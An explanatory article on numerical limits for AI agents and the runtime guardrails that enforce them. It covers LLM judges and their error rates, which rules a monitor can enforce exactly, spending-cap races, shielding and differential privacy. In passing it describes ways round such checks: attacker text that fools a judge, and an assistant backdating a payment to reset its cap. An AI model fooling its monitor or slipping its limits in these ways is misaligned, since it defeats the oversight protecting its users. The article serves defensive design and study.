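# Numerical limits on the safety, privacy and accuracy of AI systems, and what runtime guardrails can enforce

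## What is a numerical limit on an AI system, and what does a runtime guardrail do?

A numerical limit on an AI system is a number people choose that the system should not exceed. It may be a sum of money, a count of messages per hour, a share of wrong answers or an amount of leaked personal information. Some limits appear only in contracts and test reports. Others are built into a runtime guardrail, which is software that runs alongside the AI system, checks its inputs, outputs or planned actions, and can block them. "Runtime" means the time when a program is in use, rather than being built or tested.

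Guardrails matter more now that companies connect language models, the programs behind chatbots, to other software. Any language model can give bad advice, but an agent, which is a model with access to tools such as a mailbox or a bank account, can also act on it. A sent email or a completed payment is hard to undo, so a guardrail has to check such actions before the agent takes them.

### An assistant under three rules

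*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user. The assistant must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes its access.

A program can check the transfer cap from data it already holds. It keeps a daily total for each recipient, adds the proposed amount, and compares the sum with the cap. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a landlord $450 today. The program refuses a transfer of $80, which would bring the total to $530, but allows a later transfer of $50 because the refused transfer doesn't count toward the total. The program needs only a trustworthy clock from outside, to tell when a new day begins. The revocation rule is simpler. The program sets a flag when the user revokes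 access and refuses to send anything afterwards.

The rule about personal data is harder to check. The guardrail can look up whether the recipient is on the list, but whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning. Software can search for strings shaped like phone numbers or account numbers, but that search would miss "the woman in flat 4 is back on dialysis". The guardrail therefore needs a judge, a model that reads the proposed action and scores how likely it is to break the rule. Ray used mostly language models as judges and instructed them to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. On a small set of hand-picked actions, one mid-sized judge would rank a random violation of the personal-data rule above a random permitted email about 98 times in 100. That is good, but the score is still an estimate, unlike the exact total from adding $80 to $450. The judge is also often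 the same sort of model as the assistant, so text that fools one may fool the other.

### The five pieces of a guardrail

A runtime guardrail has five parts: the quantity of interest, the measurement or score that represents it, the threshold, the action taken on a violation, and the record.

The quantity of interest is what people care about, such as money lost or private facts exposed, but the program has only a measurement or a score. For the transfer cap, the two are nearly the same, although a payee with two account numbers has two daily caps unless someone tells the program that both belong to one person. For the personal-data rule, the two differ widely. A judge's score of 80 is an opinion expressed as a number, and there is no reason to assume that 80% of the emails with that score contain personal data.

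The threshold is the score at or above which the guardrail blocks, such as 35. It is chosen to meet a limit, such as letting through at most one violation in ten, and someone has to work out from labelled examples which threshold meets which limit. Limits can also apply to different kinds of error. Ray picks thresholds from the scores of known violations, which controls how many violations slip through. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents, takes its "hold" threshold from the scores of safe runs, which controls how often it interrupts them. "Calibrated to 5%" could therefore mean that a guardrail misses at most 5% of violations or that it interrupts at most 5% of safe runs.

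The gate is the part that makes the decision. Ray's gate can allow an action, block it, or replace it with another. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also send a proposed tool call back with an explanation, for instance that a user ID is missing, so that the agent can try again. After a set number of failed attempts, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, passing on the full history. Blocking is always safe for the email assistant, because doing nothing never breaks any of the three rules, but in many other jobs doing nothing can break a rule.

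Finally, a guardrail can record its decisions. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber runs around its customer-facing assistants, with one gate on the customer's request and another on the assistant's reply. For every interaction, the system stores the decision, the assistant concerned, which gate acted, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome. This log shows how often a gate blocks but not how often it is wrong, because someone would have to establish what the right decision was. If the share of blocked requests doubles overnight, the cause could be an attack or a badly worded update, and the count alone doesn't show which.

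### Two ways of being wrong

A gate can let through something it should have stopped, or stop something it should have let through. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's ready-made content-safety classifier, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents. Thirty-five were attackers' goals and 97 were ordinary user tasks. Working back from the percentages that Ray gives, and rounding, the counts come to this:

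| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Permitted | 10 | 87 | 97 |

The miss rate is the share of rule-breaking cases that the gate lets through, here 16 of 35, or 46%. The false-block rate is the share of permitted cases that it blocks, 10 of 97, or 10%. (Llama Guard's makers trained it to spot harmful content, which overlaps only partly with misuse of tools. On Ray's hand-picked actions it did better, with a miss rate of 15% and a false-block rate of 9%.)

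The two rates have different denominators, so the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common violations are. In the table, 19 of the 29 blocks were correct, but more than a quarter of the test proposals were violations, and real traffic may contain very few. Suppose one proposal in a thousand breaks a rule and both rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 proposals, the gate would stop 54 of the 100 violations and about 10,000 permitted proposals. That many false blocks could make the product unusable, even if the false-block rate looked modest in the test.

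With a single judge, the gate can't reduce both misses and wrongful blocks by moving its one threshold. Some permitted emails look suspicious and some violations look innocent, so their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted cases. When one of Ray's smaller judges was used on the hand-picked actions with a 30% limit on misses, the gate wrongly blocked 9% of permitted actions. At a 20% limit it blocked 15% of them, and at 10% it blocked 58%. At 5% it blocked everything, which satisfies any limit on misses but makes the gate useless.

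That trade-off depends on the judge and the information it has. A larger judge in the same test met the 10% limit while wrongly blocking only 3% of permitted actions. Better instructions can also help. Pal and colleagues started with a judge that had only a general description of the assistant, gave it a list of permitted purposes, and then refined the list's wording after studying the judge's mistakes. These changes cut the miss rate on their benchmark from 25.0% to 4.7%, while the false-block rate hardly moved from 3.7%. Adding a list of forbidden purposes reduced misses further, to 2.0%, but raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

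Speed is also part of the trade-off. Uber wanted each check to take less than about a tenth of a second, since customers wait while it runs. In the team's comparison of models, the one Uber deployed let through 15% of a set of generic attacks, while another candidate let through 7%. The deployed model took a median of 95 milliseconds, against 150 for the other, and approved 99 to 100% of ordinary requests. That is probably a sensible choice for a service of this kind, but it means the miss rate depends partly on a decision about how long customers should wait.

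### Exact enforcement, statistical guarantees and measured rates

People make three kinds of claim about how well a limit holds, and the three differ a great deal in strength.

Exact enforcement means that the gate blocks every forbidden case and passes every permitted one. A gate can enforce the transfer cap and the revocation rule exactly if it meets certain conditions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which proposes a gate for agents' actions, takes these conditions from the computer scientist James Anderson's old criteria for a "reference monitor": the gate must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. If the assistant can reach the bank by a second route that bypasses the gate, the cap does not limit transfers made that way. Some rules that look precise cannot be enforced exactly, and there are proofs about which rules can be.

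A statistical guarantee is a proved limit on an average error rate, and it holds only if stated assumptions about the data hold. It is the strongest guarantee the personal-data rule can have when it relies on a fallible judge. In Ray's version, someone collects known violations with their scores (a calibration set) and uses them to choose the threshold. The crucial assumption is that old and new violations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the old ones can stand in for the new. If so, the average miss rate stays below the chosen limit. This average is taken over many possible calibration sets and many future cases, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular email. A 10% limit still allows an average of one violation in ten to get through. An attacker who writes messages to get past the judge breaks the exchangeability assumption. Ray states that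 "certified" does not mean "universal semantic safety".

A measured rate is how often something happened in a particular set of cases. Pal and colleagues report that in production Uber's guardrail has a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. These are the company's own figures, and no theorem guarantees them. They have some value, but they don't carry over reliably to other cases. Guardrails built around the same classifier model missed 15% of generic attacks in one of the team's tests and 4.7% of violations on its benchmark. All of these numbers can be correct because they were measured on different cases.

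A gate's measured error rate depends as much on how the test cases are labeled as on the cases themselves. The Uber team also tried messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the gate blocked 92.2% of them. The false-block rate on the whole test is 3.6% if these messages count as violations and 17.1% if they count as permitted, even though the gate's decisions are the same. Someone has to decide what the rule means before anyone can measure the gate's error rate, and readers often can't tell from a single published percentage what was decided.

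### Where the metaphor misleads

The word "guardrail" suggests something sturdier than most AI guardrails are. dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), which came out of a staff debate at the digital agency, gives the case against the word on the grounds that a physical barrier is tangible and fairly predictable, and that when it fails people can usually see the damage and where it gave way. Safety researchers at the University of York had raised a related objection in a December 2024 white paper, *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), suggested that the common idea of guardrails may be too simple and looked to safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk.

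The guardrail metaphor works for an unmanned aircraft. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Instruments continuously measure the aircraft's speed and its angle of attack (the angle between wing and airflow), and engineers know roughly where the stall begins. They can set the limit some way short of that point, so that the control system has time to react.

The other is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In severe cases doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* why sudden changes of dose are dangerous. The half-life of the most common of these drugs is seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. A guardrail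 that waited for the patient's readings to cross a limit would act too late, because the harm would already have begun.

The researchers also measured how often the problem can arise. They trained a program on American hospital records to recommend doses, then compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done for 2,160 other patients. They looked for the largest possible jump, which is from no vasopressor to the highest dose level, or the reverse, in a single step. Clinicians had made that jump with 2.6% of patients, while the program would have made it with 35%. The figure fell to 7.87% when the researchers changed the program itself, giving it the latest change in dose as an input and penalising very large jumps during training. They used only past records and treated no patients on the program's recommendations.

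A gate could have capped the change in dose instead, as exactly as it caps a bank transfer, because the previous dose and the proposed dose are both data that a program holds. But the change in dose is only a stand-in for harm, and someone would have to choose the cap. The penalty in the study applied to changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. On the study's own figures, a jump from the lowest non-zero dose level to the highest is 0.746, so it was not penalised and did not count towards the 7.87% either. Choosing what to watch for also takes clinical knowledge. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a follow-up study of a similar program called the AI Clinician, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards before identifying the unsafe scenarios.

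Blocking a dose also creates a problem that the email assistant does not have, because giving nothing to a patient who depends on the drug is itself a sudden change. The gate would have to substitute another dose, which means it would be prescribing.

Safety engineers customarily rank controls from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, redesigning the system so that the hazard is rarer or milder, adding protective devices that step in when something goes wrong, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. Denying an AI assistant access to the bank removes the hazard of overspending, while never keeping more than $500 in its account is a redesign that limits how much it can overspend. A runtime guardrail, such as a gate that checks each transfer, is a protective device, so it ranks third, above an alert to the user. The change to the sepsis program was a redesign, which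 ranks above a gate, but it still left 170 of the 2,160 patients facing the largest jump. A hospital that had made that change would still have good reason to put a gate on the dose and keep a clinician at the bedside.

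## Which limits can a program enforce exactly?

The email assistant's transfer cap and revocation rule looked easy to enforce, and its personal-data rule looked hard. The theory of program monitoring, which predates language models, explains the difference. It also shows that no gate can enforce certain limits that look as simple as the cap.

### Rules with a definite moment of violation

An assistant's work can be treated as a sequence of actions, such as a payment, an email and another payment, that may go on indefinitely. A rule divides all possible sequences into permitted and forbidden ones. The rule is a safety property if every forbidden sequence breaks it at some finite step and no later action can undo the violation. Let P be the set of permitted infinite sequences. P is a safety property if, for every infinite sequence x outside P, there is a number n such that no sequence beginning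 with the first n actions of x belongs to P. Those first n actions are called a "bad prefix".

A rule is a "safety" property, in the technical sense used here, if each violation happens at a specific point and nothing later can undo it. The term has little to do with harm. A ban on emails containing the letter Q is a safety property. So is the transfer cap, because the payment that takes a recipient's total past $500 breaks it, whatever happens afterwards.

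No finite record can prove that an assistant has broken a rule that every customer must eventually get a reply. Even if a customer has waited a year, the reply could still arrive tomorrow. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, a 2015 paper on monitors, uses the standard term "liveness properties" for such rules, which require a certain "good thing" to happen in every valid run.

The personal-data rule is also a safety property, because the violation is complete once the email is sent, even if the gate didn't detect it. A gate can therefore fail to enforce a rule either because violations never occur at a definite step or because the gate can't recognise the step at which they do.

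### From stopping programs to blocking payments

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

His argument starts from the fact that a monitor observes only one run of the program, so it can enforce only rules that can be checked on a single run. It can't enforce rules about information flow, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different. The monitor also can't observe future steps. It must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps could repair it, because the program might end at that point. Finally, the monitor must reject any unacceptable run after a finite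 number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

Ray carries this result over to gates for AI agents, where two things change. An agent's actions carry data of unlimited variety, such as names and amounts, and many of them are irreversible. The gate also blocks a single action and lets the agent carry on, whereas Schneider's monitor halts the program. (Schneider had already noted that letting a program try another step would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.)

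Ray makes two demands of a gate. Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through must never form a bad prefix. And if everything the agent proposes is permitted, the gate must leave all of it alone. According to Ray's Theorem 1, a gate can meet both demands for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories are still acceptable. (The theorem sets aside the trivial case of a rule that permits nothing.)

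The first half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history, works out what the history would become if the proposed action went ahead, and blocks the action if the result is a bad prefix. The second half is by contradiction. Suppose a gate met both demands for a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden sequence whose every beginning is also the beginning of some permitted sequence. If that sequence is proposed one action at a time, the gate has to allow each action, because it must not disturb permitted sequences. The whole forbidden sequence then takes place, which contradicts the assumption. The result still holds if the gate can make random choices or replace actions instead of blocking them.

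The theorem assumes that the facts supplied to the gate are correct. If an infallible source supplied the fact of whether each email contained personal data, the gate could also enforce that rule exactly. The theorem doesn't guarantee exact enforcement when a fallible judge supplies that fact.

### The daily cap, one payment at a time

For the daily cap, the gate keeps a separate total for each combination of recipient and day. With the cap at $500, a short run might look like this:

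| Proposed transfer | Day | Total so far | Sum to test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to the plumber | Monday | $0 | $300 | Allow |
| $250 to the plumber | Monday | $300 | $550 | Block |
| $250 to the landlord | Monday | $0 | $250 | Allow |
| $200 to the plumber | Monday | $300 | $500 | Allow |
| $1 to the plumber | Monday | $500 | $501 | Block |
| $250 to the plumber | Tuesday | $0 | $250 | Allow |

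Tuesday's transfers count toward a new total, so nobody has to reset anything at midnight. In Ray's design, the trusted clock attaches the day to each transfer. If the assistant could fill in the date itself, it could put tomorrow's date on a payment and get a new $500 limit.

The gate enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what the writer meant. The assistant can send the plumber $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01 without exceeding the daily cap. Someone who meant "no more than $500 in any 24 hours" needs a different rule.

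The cap also depends on how a transfer is defined. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has found every way of sending a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. Whoever writes the cap would similarly have to consider gift cards, standing orders and refunds sent to the wrong account.

### Why no gate can ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed

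Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment of $300. If the gate blocks it, the gate has prevented a sequence that the rule permits, a payment followed by its confirmation. If the gate allows it and no confirmation ever comes, the assistant has broken the rule and the money is gone. Waiting doesn't help, because the confirmation could always still arrive later.

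A more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This works only if the action can be delayed until then. A payment can be held for a manager's approval, but not for the recipient's receipt, which can't exist until the money has arrived.

Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem if the deadline is set in clock time. "Every payment must be confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is evident once the 24 hours are up, but a gate can't enforce it either. Schneider discusses a similar rule, that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop a program, but it can only observe the clock, so the deadline passes whatever the monitor does. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it,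 because halting the program also halts the count. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account, and Ray credits their line of work with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

Other repairs work, but they change the rule. A program can enforce "no payment before a manager has confirmed it". It can also enforce "no new payment while three are awaiting confirmation", though this allows up to three payments that nobody ever confirms. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce, in which a monitor forbids a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service. The seller can still comply by doing nothing. The buyer would prefer a guarantee of delivery, but that is not a safety property.

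### Checking a rule before relying on it

Enforcing a rule is a different task from working out in advance what it will do. Suppose someone wants to block transfers to any recipient whose total is between $400 and $500 but swaps the two numbers. The rule now applies only when the total is both above $500 and below $400, so it never blocks anything. A good checking tool would warn about this. Ray proves that for some policy languages, no tool can always determine correctly whether a rule can ever block anything.

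Whether an arbitrary rule can ever fire becomes undecidable when a language offers two counters that can go up and down and lets rules test whether a counter is at zero. Two such counters are enough, with suitable encoding, to carry out any computation. Ray uses this to turn a program into a rule. Each action by the agent advances the program by one instruction, and reaching the program's end counts as a violation. The rule can fire only if the program eventually halts, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt. A gate can still enforce each such rule exactly by running the program alongside the agent and blocking the action that would finish it.

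The question becomes decidable under tighter conditions. Counters may only rise. Rules may compare a counter with fixed numbers but not with another counter, and an action concerning one recipient may read and change only that recipient's totals. (Ray also allows a fixed set of totals for the whole system.)

Under these conditions, the tool has a finite number of situations to examine. With a $500 cap in whole dollars, a total of $501 has the same consequences as a total of $9,000, so the tool needs to distinguish only 502 cases, one for each total from $0 to $500 and one for all larger totals. Because recipients don't affect one another, a cap that can fire at all can fire with a single recipient, so the tool checks only one. The search may still be slow. Ray's result puts the problem in PSPACE, which limits the memory the search needs but sets no practical limit on the time.

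Ordinary caps, quotas and rate limits fit these conditions, and so do revocation and "log in before you read". The daily cap fits because each new day starts a fresh total instead of lowering the old one. A cap over a rolling 24 hours doesn't fit, because its total has to fall as old payments drop out. "Refunds must not exceed payments" doesn't fit either, because it compares two rising totals, and the gap between them can go up and down like a single counter that is allowed to fall. A gate can still enforce both of these rules while the system runs, but allowing them removes the guarantee that a tool can check every rule written in the same language.

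### What policy languages for agents can express

Developers can write rules like these in policy languages, which are small programming languages for stating what an agent may do. Ray sorts several recent ones by the kind of guarantee they allow. Ray reads AgentSpec as a set of rules that a program can check against known facts, so it falls under Theorem 1. It can enforce all the safety properties that its checks can represent, but no others. Progent controls which tools an agent may call, using a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Ray judges that Progent's common rules, which give an agent only the access its task needs, fall within the checkable class.

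Another system in the comparison enforces rules about the order of events and can replace an action as well as block it, provided that a safe replacement exists. GuardAgent, by contrast, has a language model write the checking code. A mistake in that code causes misses and false blocks like those of a fallible judge, even though the code may look like an exact rule. Ray classified these systems from their designs, not by testing them.

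Whether a rule language can express a limit exactly depends mostly on the facts available to its rules. "At most five emails an hour" requires a count and a clock. A developer could write "never send an email that would embarrass the company" in the same notation, but the gate would have to call a judge to decide whether an email was embarrassing.

### Limits on physical systems

A payment gate can wait until the last moment to block a transfer, because blocking it leaves the balance unchanged. But a program that keeps a car from going over a cliff has to act before the car reaches the edge, while there is still room to stop.

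*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for controllers that learn by trial and error. Before the controller runs, an algorithm uses the safety rule and a model of the surroundings to set up a game between the two sides. It then finds every state from which the controller can still avoid breaking the rule, whatever the surroundings do. A program called a "shield" permits only actions that keep the controller within those states. It can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or check the controller's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe.

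A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. A shield built on those figures may therefore let the car approach a cliff without slowing until it is 40 metres from the edge. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres and will go over, even though the speedometer and the shield's arithmetic were both right.

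Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real surroundings can do, but it doesn't have to be detailed. For example, a designer could assume that the road is always wet, and the shield would brake earlier than necessary on dry days. Someone still has to know how bad road conditions can get. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as its title indicates, belongs to current work on learning the model from data. A shield built that way inherits any errors in the learned model, so its guarantee is no longer exact.

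### Spending caps in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers usually manage to cap what an agent spends on its own model calls, though this ought to be the easiest numerical limit to enforce. Khan, an independent researcher, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects for building agents. The most serious case cost one user about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because a fault made it loop.

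Khan chose well-known projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that either offered a budget setting or had a user report with a complaint about runaway costs in its title. Khan then searched the projects' reports for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, and most of the rest were either admissions by maintainers that a cap was missing or broken, or requests for a cap. A second person labelled the reports independently and agreed with Khan on 89% of them, but that check used a different set of labels from the grouping that produced the count of 63.

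The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening in unrelated projects. It can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having the problem and had no count of the runs that stayed within budget. Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found at least one report of a likely case in 12 of them, but this doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend.

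Some of the projects had no spending cap, and others limited something else. Khan tested five existing mechanisms with a cap of two cents, on a task that made the agent retry repeatedly, and all five overspent in every one of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps or turns, which doesn't reliably limit spending when some steps cost far more than others. The other two tracked spending but checked the total only after each call, when the agent had already spent the money.

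Checking the balance before each call isn't enough either if several agents share a budget. Suppose $10 is left and two sub-agents each request an $8 call. The program checks the balance for the first, finds $10, and starts the call. It deducts the cost only when the call finishes, seconds later. If it checks the balance for the second sub-agent before then, it still finds $10 and starts that call too. The two calls cost $16 in total, although each was within the recorded balance when the program checked. Ray's theorem assumes that the gate has a record of every earlier action when it decides on the next one, but here the record doesn't yet include the first call.

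The remedy is to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The program would reserve $8 for one sub-agent, leaving $2, and refuse the other. If the call turned out to cost $7, the program would put $1 back. It could instead give each sub-agent $5 at the start, but then neither could make its call.

Khan tested this kind of race with three sub-agents. In the main comparison, each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), so three calls cost 69 units.

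| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, cost recorded afterwards | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, cost reserved under a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, cost reserved under a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

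Khan's abstract reports that the version with the race condition overshot in all 30 runs, while three disciplined alternatives never overshot in 30 runs each, although the results list four alternatives. The settings removed nearly all randomness, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. They show how the race works but don't estimate how often it happens.

Some of the zero-overspend results are also weaker evidence than others. The split budget with a cap of 60 never overspent because it never spent anything. The locked Rust version had a shorter prompt that used one unit of the budget per call, so it would have stayed under the cap even without a lock. The two Python versions are the most useful comparison because they used the same prompt and cap. Khan also varied the cap, and the racy version overspent only when the cap was below 69, so a developer who tested it with a generous budget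 would not see the problem.

The other versions are written in Rust, which let Khan write the budget so that a program that gives the same budget to two sub-agents will not compile. This protects against a programmer who forgets the lock. It does not make the cap any tighter, and a four-line Python counter did just as well with a single agent.

The amount of a bank transfer is part of the email assistant's proposal, but nobody knows the price of a model call until the model has finished. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, for both input and output text. The gate therefore has to reserve an estimate, and the spending cap holds only if the estimate is never too low.

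High estimates make the gate block spending that the cap permits, so strictly speaking this isn't exact enforcement. In the locked Python version, two calls would have cost 46 units, within the cap of 60, but each call had to reserve 31, so the gate allowed only one. The standard estimator works from the length of the request and adds a safety margin. Khan puts its over-reservation at 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so some very high estimates pull up the average. In a trial with a five-cent cap and 40 tasks, the gate served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand brings the estimate close to the true cost, but adds between one and two seconds to each call.

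The cap can fail completely for reasoning models, because they produce hidden text while working towards an answer, and providers charge for it. Khan reports that this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. The usual setting for the maximum length of an answer doesn't limit the hidden text, so an estimate based on that setting may be far too low. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's limits on reasoning, with the budget program as a second layer.

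The gate also depends on the provider to report each call's cost, just as the daily transfer cap depends on its clock. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, by 13.9% on average. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, and the average overspend was 138%. Comparing the program's total with the real bill after every third call reduced the number of overspending sessions to 593 in 1,000 and the average overspend to 22.9%.

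A provider can avoid much of this by enforcing a cap on its own servers, where the customer's code can't bypass it. Khan considers such caps stronger than anything the customer can build. But they generally apply to a whole account or a single call, and they can't divide a budget among the agents in one session or limit total spending across two providers.

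## Can privacy be set as a number?

A program can cap an agent's spending because every payment has a known amount. Capping privacy loss in the same way requires a number for the loss from each use of people's records, and an answer computed from the records or a model trained on them doesn't come with one. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2006, provides this number, called ε (epsilon). Software can add up the ε of many uses and stop when the total reaches a limit.

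The definition applies to a procedure, such as a way of training a model or answering a question, not to a single output. Schneider's argument about information flow implies that a gate can't calculate ε from a finished answer, because it observes only one run. Instead, a designer builds randomness into the procedure and proves a limit on how much its outputs can depend on any one record. The program then only has to keep a running total of ε.

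### What ε limits

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 22,000 when ε = 10. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published someone's record in full with a probability of at most δ would still satisfy the definition.

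Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the count has a "sensitivity" of 1. The standard method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, the noise moves the published figure up or down by 1 on average. At ε = 10, the average shift is only 0.1, and rounding the result to the nearest whole number gives the exact count 99.3% of the time.

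The same inequality limits anyone who tests whether a particular person's record was in the data. Such a test has a false-positive rate, f, which is how often it reports the record as present when it was absent. It also has a detection rate, which is how often it correctly reports the record as present. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of systems that answer questions from private documents, gives two ceilings on the detection rate. With δ = 0, they are e^ε × f and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − f), and the lower one applies. The first comes from applying the definition to the outputs on which the test reports "present", and the second from applying it to those on which the test reports "absent". For a test with 1% false positives, the ceilings work out as follows:

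| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

Random guessing would detect 1%, so at ε = 1 the tester can do only slightly better than chance. The maximum detection rate rises steeply between ε = 3 and ε = 5, and at ε = 10 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

These are upper limits for the best possible test, and real attacks may be much less successful. Zhang cites two evaluations at ε = 10 in which the attack ranked a document from the collection above an outside document 45% to 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Without protection, the figure was 61% to 66%. The theorem's upper limit at ε = 10 is 99.995%, so it doesn't guarantee the near-chance results, which were measured on particular systems against particular attacks. Zhang adds that the outside documents came from a different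 distribution, so the scores may partly reflect differences in content between the two sets.

### Training a model within a privacy budget

Language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them word for word. To train a model, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would adjust the model (its gradient), and applies the combined adjustment, over and over. The usual private version is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, break each round into four steps:

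1. The program selects each example for the batch at random, with a fixed probability.
2. It calculates each selected example's gradient and, if the gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrinks it to C. This is known as clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It updates the model with the noisy total.

Clipping gives the total a known sensitivity, because no example can change it by more than C. A program called an accountant then calculates ε for the whole run from the selection probability, the amount of noise relative to C, the number of rounds and δ. A developer can also choose ε first and then search for an amount of noise that meets it.

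The program has all these quantities, so it can enforce the limit without a judge. The differential privacy guarantee also holds for any data, including text that an attacker planted, as long as the code matches the proof. It doesn't require old and new cases to be exchangeable, as the guarantee available for the email assistant's personal-data rule did.

The best-known example is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. When Google Research announced it in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 rounds, each using about 518,000 text sequences on average. At ε = 2, a test that wrongly flags 1% of sequences outside the training data can correctly flag at most 7.4% of those in it.

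That protection applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or even a document. Google's software split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three was more common, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. If a short document's seven copies fall in seven different sequences, the general rule for groups of records multiplies ε by seven, to 14, and raises δ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. By the same rule, someone whose phone number appears on fifty web pages has a far weaker guarantee than ε = 2.

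Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They took about a million passages of training text, gave each model 50 tokens from every passage, and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect.

Private training greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without private training, and 6% for the much older GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports results on FactScore, which estimates the share of claims in a text that are true. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged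 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. Privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two Gemma models, since VaultGemma used an older architecture and training recipe.

Google Research's posts up to July 2026 mention no successor to VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) instead presents the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data. This is much cheaper than training a model privately from scratch, but the resulting ε covers only the company's data. If the original model had memorised someone's address, private fine-tuning would not remove it.

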